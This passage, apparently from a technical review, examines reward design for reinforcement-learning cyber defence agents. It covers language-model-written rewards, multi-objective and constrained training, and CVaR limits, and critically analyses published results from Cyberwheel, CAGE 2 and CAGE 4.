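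A language model can also set the reward values. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a description of a simulator called Cyberwheel and a reward written by human experts, and asked it to make the defender more "proactive". On their 15-host network, the defender could only place a decoy, remove one or do nothing.

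| Defender's action | Experts' reward | First model-written reward | Second model-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a decoy | −20 | +20, and +2 per step | −5, and −0.5 per step |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10, and −2 per step | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −5, and −1 per step | −5, and −1 per step |

The per-step amounts recur until the episode ends, so early actions affect the total most. Under the first model-written reward, a decoy placed at the start of a 100-step episode earns about 220 points even if the attacker never touches it. For the second, the researchers asked the model to include a penalty for decoys. The resulting reward had one, but its penalty for doing nothing was larger. Counting only these direct rewards and penalties, the defender should always place another decoy rather than wait.

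Claude also rewrote the part of the reward that scores the attacker's actions, once for a "stealthy" attacker and once for an "aggressive" one. With the experts' original version, that made nine combinations of attack and defence terms. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a defender on each and measured how long the attacker took to cause its first Impact. The table gives the number of steps after which 95% of test episodes still had no Impact, so higher is better.

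| Attack terms in the reward | Experts' defence terms | First model-written | Second model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' original | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| "Stealthy" | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| "Aggressive" | 10 | 12 | 15 |

This measure doesn't depend on the training reward, so it can compare rewards fairly, unlike the scores in *Ask the Expert*. By this measure, the second model-written reward did best in two rows, and the experts' reward did best in the other. When both used the original attack terms, the first model-written reward led to far more decoys than the experts' reward, but the attacker caused damage sooner.

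Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a defender should switch between policies according to the type of attacker it meets. Their experiment doesn't support this, because the attacker followed the same script in all nine combinations. Only the numbers in the defender's reward changed, so a defender couldn't tell the attacker types apart by their behaviour. The figures are also imprecise, because each comes from 50 test episodes and the worst 5% is only two or three episodes.

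A language model can save a designer time and produce several candidate rewards to test. But the reward values it chooses are as arbitrary as a human's until someone tests the resulting agents on a separate measure.

### Keeping security and availability apart

Multi-objective reinforcement learning lets designers postpone deciding how much each objective should count. At each step, the agent receives separate rewards, such as one for security and one for users' access. The training algorithm estimates the future return for each reward separately and combines the estimates using weights that the designer supplies. Training with several sets of weights produces several policies, so an operator can choose among them based on their actual results instead of guessing the right weights beforehand.

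In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024) tried this on an enlarged CAGE 2 network with nine user machines and six enterprise servers. Episodes lasted 512 steps, and the attacker was Meander. The security objective was the standard CAGE 2 reward. The access objective counted how many network ports a simulated user could reach on a randomly chosen machine. Resetting a machine closes any extra ports the defender has opened there, so the two objectives can conflict.

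They trained policies with 11 sets of weights and tested each for 1,000 episodes. The table gives five of the results, matched to the weights by their order in the published list. Higher is better in both columns.

| Weight on security | Weight on access | Security return | Access return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −741 | 3,535 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −2,731 | 5,449 |
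| 0 | 1.0 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

Moving from the first row to the second loses 54 points of security and increases access by half, whereas moving from the fourth row to the last loses 1,846 points and barely improves access. A designer who trained one agent on one weighted sum would never see how much worse the second trade is.

The menu is imperfect, however, because the policy trained with a weight of 0.6 on security did worse on both objectives than the one trained with 0.7. If each policy were the best attainable for its weight, neither would do worse than the other on both objectives, so chance in training must have affected some of the results.

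The access measure is also questionable. The only services a CAGE 2 defender can start are decoys, so some of the measured "access" may be to fake services that no user needs. The security return still contains all of CAGE 2's hand-set penalties, including the one for Restore, so the operator can choose how to weigh security against access but not, say, a lost laptop against a lost server.

Separating the rest would take a lot of training time. Each policy took about four hours to train, and three objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 give 66 combinations, so training them all would take about 264 hours. O'Driscoll and colleagues also tried a single network meant to produce any trade-off on request. It took 48 hours to train and then behaved much the same whatever they requested. They suspect that the environment was too random for training to separate the effects of good decisions from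 luck.

Keeping rewards separate may help even when the trade-off is fixed. In another experiment, O'Driscoll and colleagues split the CAGE 2 reward into two equally weighted parts, one for the attacker's access and one for Impacts and Restores. Equal weighting keeps the original reward's proportions, so the best policy is unchanged. Yet over ten training runs, agents trained on the separate parts learned about 30% faster and finished with a reward about 17% higher than agents trained on the single sum. The original reward values therefore can't explain why the single-sum agents fell short. Those agents had failed to learn the best policy for those values, as the DN agents had in Yawning Titan.

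### Setting limits instead of prices

An operator may find it easier to limit the defender to 50 machine resets a day than to decide how many points to deduct for each reset. Constrained reinforcement learning uses such limits directly. The designer chooses a quantity to limit, called a cost, such as the number of Restores or Impacts in an episode, and sets a limit d. Training then searches for the policy with the highest return among those whose average cost is at most d.

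The usual method still puts a price on the cost, but the algorithm sets that price. It trains the agent on

return − λ × (cost − d)

and adjusts the price λ (lambda) after each batch of episodes:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

where η (eta) controls the size of the adjustment. As *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains, the price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it has room to spare. For example, with a limit of 50 Restores and η = 0.01, an agent that restores 355 times raises the price by 3.05 points per Restore. If it then cuts back to 15 Restores, the price falls by 0.35 after each batch.

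The penalty for Restores may never settle, so the agent can alternate between too many Restores and too few, with the right number only on average. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) warns that such an agent may break its limits badly during training, and that the process doesn't directly yield a single policy that is both safe and optimal. Breaking limits in a simulator does no harm, but the designer has to test whether the final policy complies.

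For a factory, the natural quantity to limit is the number of Impacts on the operational server. SPN's penalty for an Impact stays at 1 however many Impacts the agent allows, whereas a constrained version would keep raising the penalty until Impacts fell below the limit. The agent still couldn't tell from a larger penalty which earlier mistakes let the attacker through, so learning could remain slow.

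### Testing limits in CAGE 4

Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, tested limits on the actions of the five-agent teams in CAGE 4. The limits were 50 Restores per episode, 20 firewall changes and 10 Restores when no alert was visible. The software also blocked an action once its limit was reached. The table gives the main results, where returns closer to zero are better.

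| Defender | Average return | Average return, worst 10% | Restores | Episodes over the Restore limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0 | 0% |
| Random actions | −5,149 | −6,737 | 426 | 100% |
| PPO team without limits | −3,979 | −5,864 | 355 | 100% |
| PPO team with limits | −6,992 | −9,694 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Silva's full system | −8,144 | −11,074 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

The limits worked as intended, but the resulting defenders were useless. The PPO team with limits scored 200 points worse than a team that did nothing, and the inactive team also satisfied every limit. Silva notes that the constrained team had no "catastrophic" episodes, defined by the average number of alerts, but the inactive team had none either.

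One possible explanation is that the penalty for a Restore rose too far and fell too slowly. The constrained team finished well below its limit of 50, so it could have used more Restores. Training in the main comparison lasted 200 episodes. If the software adjusted the penalty every eight episodes, as it did in the full system, it made only 25 adjustments. At the rates in the example above, reversing a single early increase of 3.05 would take nine of them. But somewhat longer training did not help. In two further runs of 300 episodes each, the constrained team used even fewer Restores, about 10 per episode, and its average return of −6,962 was still worse than that of the team that did nothing.

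The choice of what to limit also matters. All three of Silva's limits apply to disruption by the defender, so a defender that does nothing always meets them. A limit on Impacts would rule out doing nothing whenever the attacker could reach the server. The reward could then favour, among the defenders that meet the limit, the one that interrupts users least.

### Limiting the worst cases

A defender can stay within a limit on average Impacts and still have a few disastrous episodes. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) would catch this, because it applies to the worst 5% of episodes. For training, it helps to write CVaR in a different form:

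CVaR = the smallest value, over all q, of q + E[max(0, X − q)] / 0.05

Here X is the number of Impacts in an episode, and the best q is a threshold that separates the worst 5% of episodes from the rest. With a weight λ on this quantity, an episode gets no extra penalty for Impacts up to q and an extra penalty of 20λ for each Impact above it. The algorithm adjusts q and λ during training. Training needs large batches because only about one episode in 20 provides any signal for avoiding disasters.

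Bates and colleagues call training with CVaR a promising direction and leave it to future work. Silva's study comes closest to testing this, but it changes how much each episode counts in training instead of setting a limit. One agent team learned only from the worst tenth of its episodes. Its return averaged −5,131 overall and −6,509 in the worst 10%. A comparable team that learned from every episode did better on both measures, with −3,937 and −6,226. However, the first team trained for 100 episodes and the second for 200, and each result comes from a single training run.

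Silva's full system also includes a term for the worst episodes, but the published formula seems to work backwards. It subtracts a tenth of the worst episode's learning signal in each batch of eight, so that episode counts for less than the others. The full system's poor results are therefore weak evidence about whether training on tail risk works. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a cyber defence agent trained under a limit on either CVaR or Impacts.
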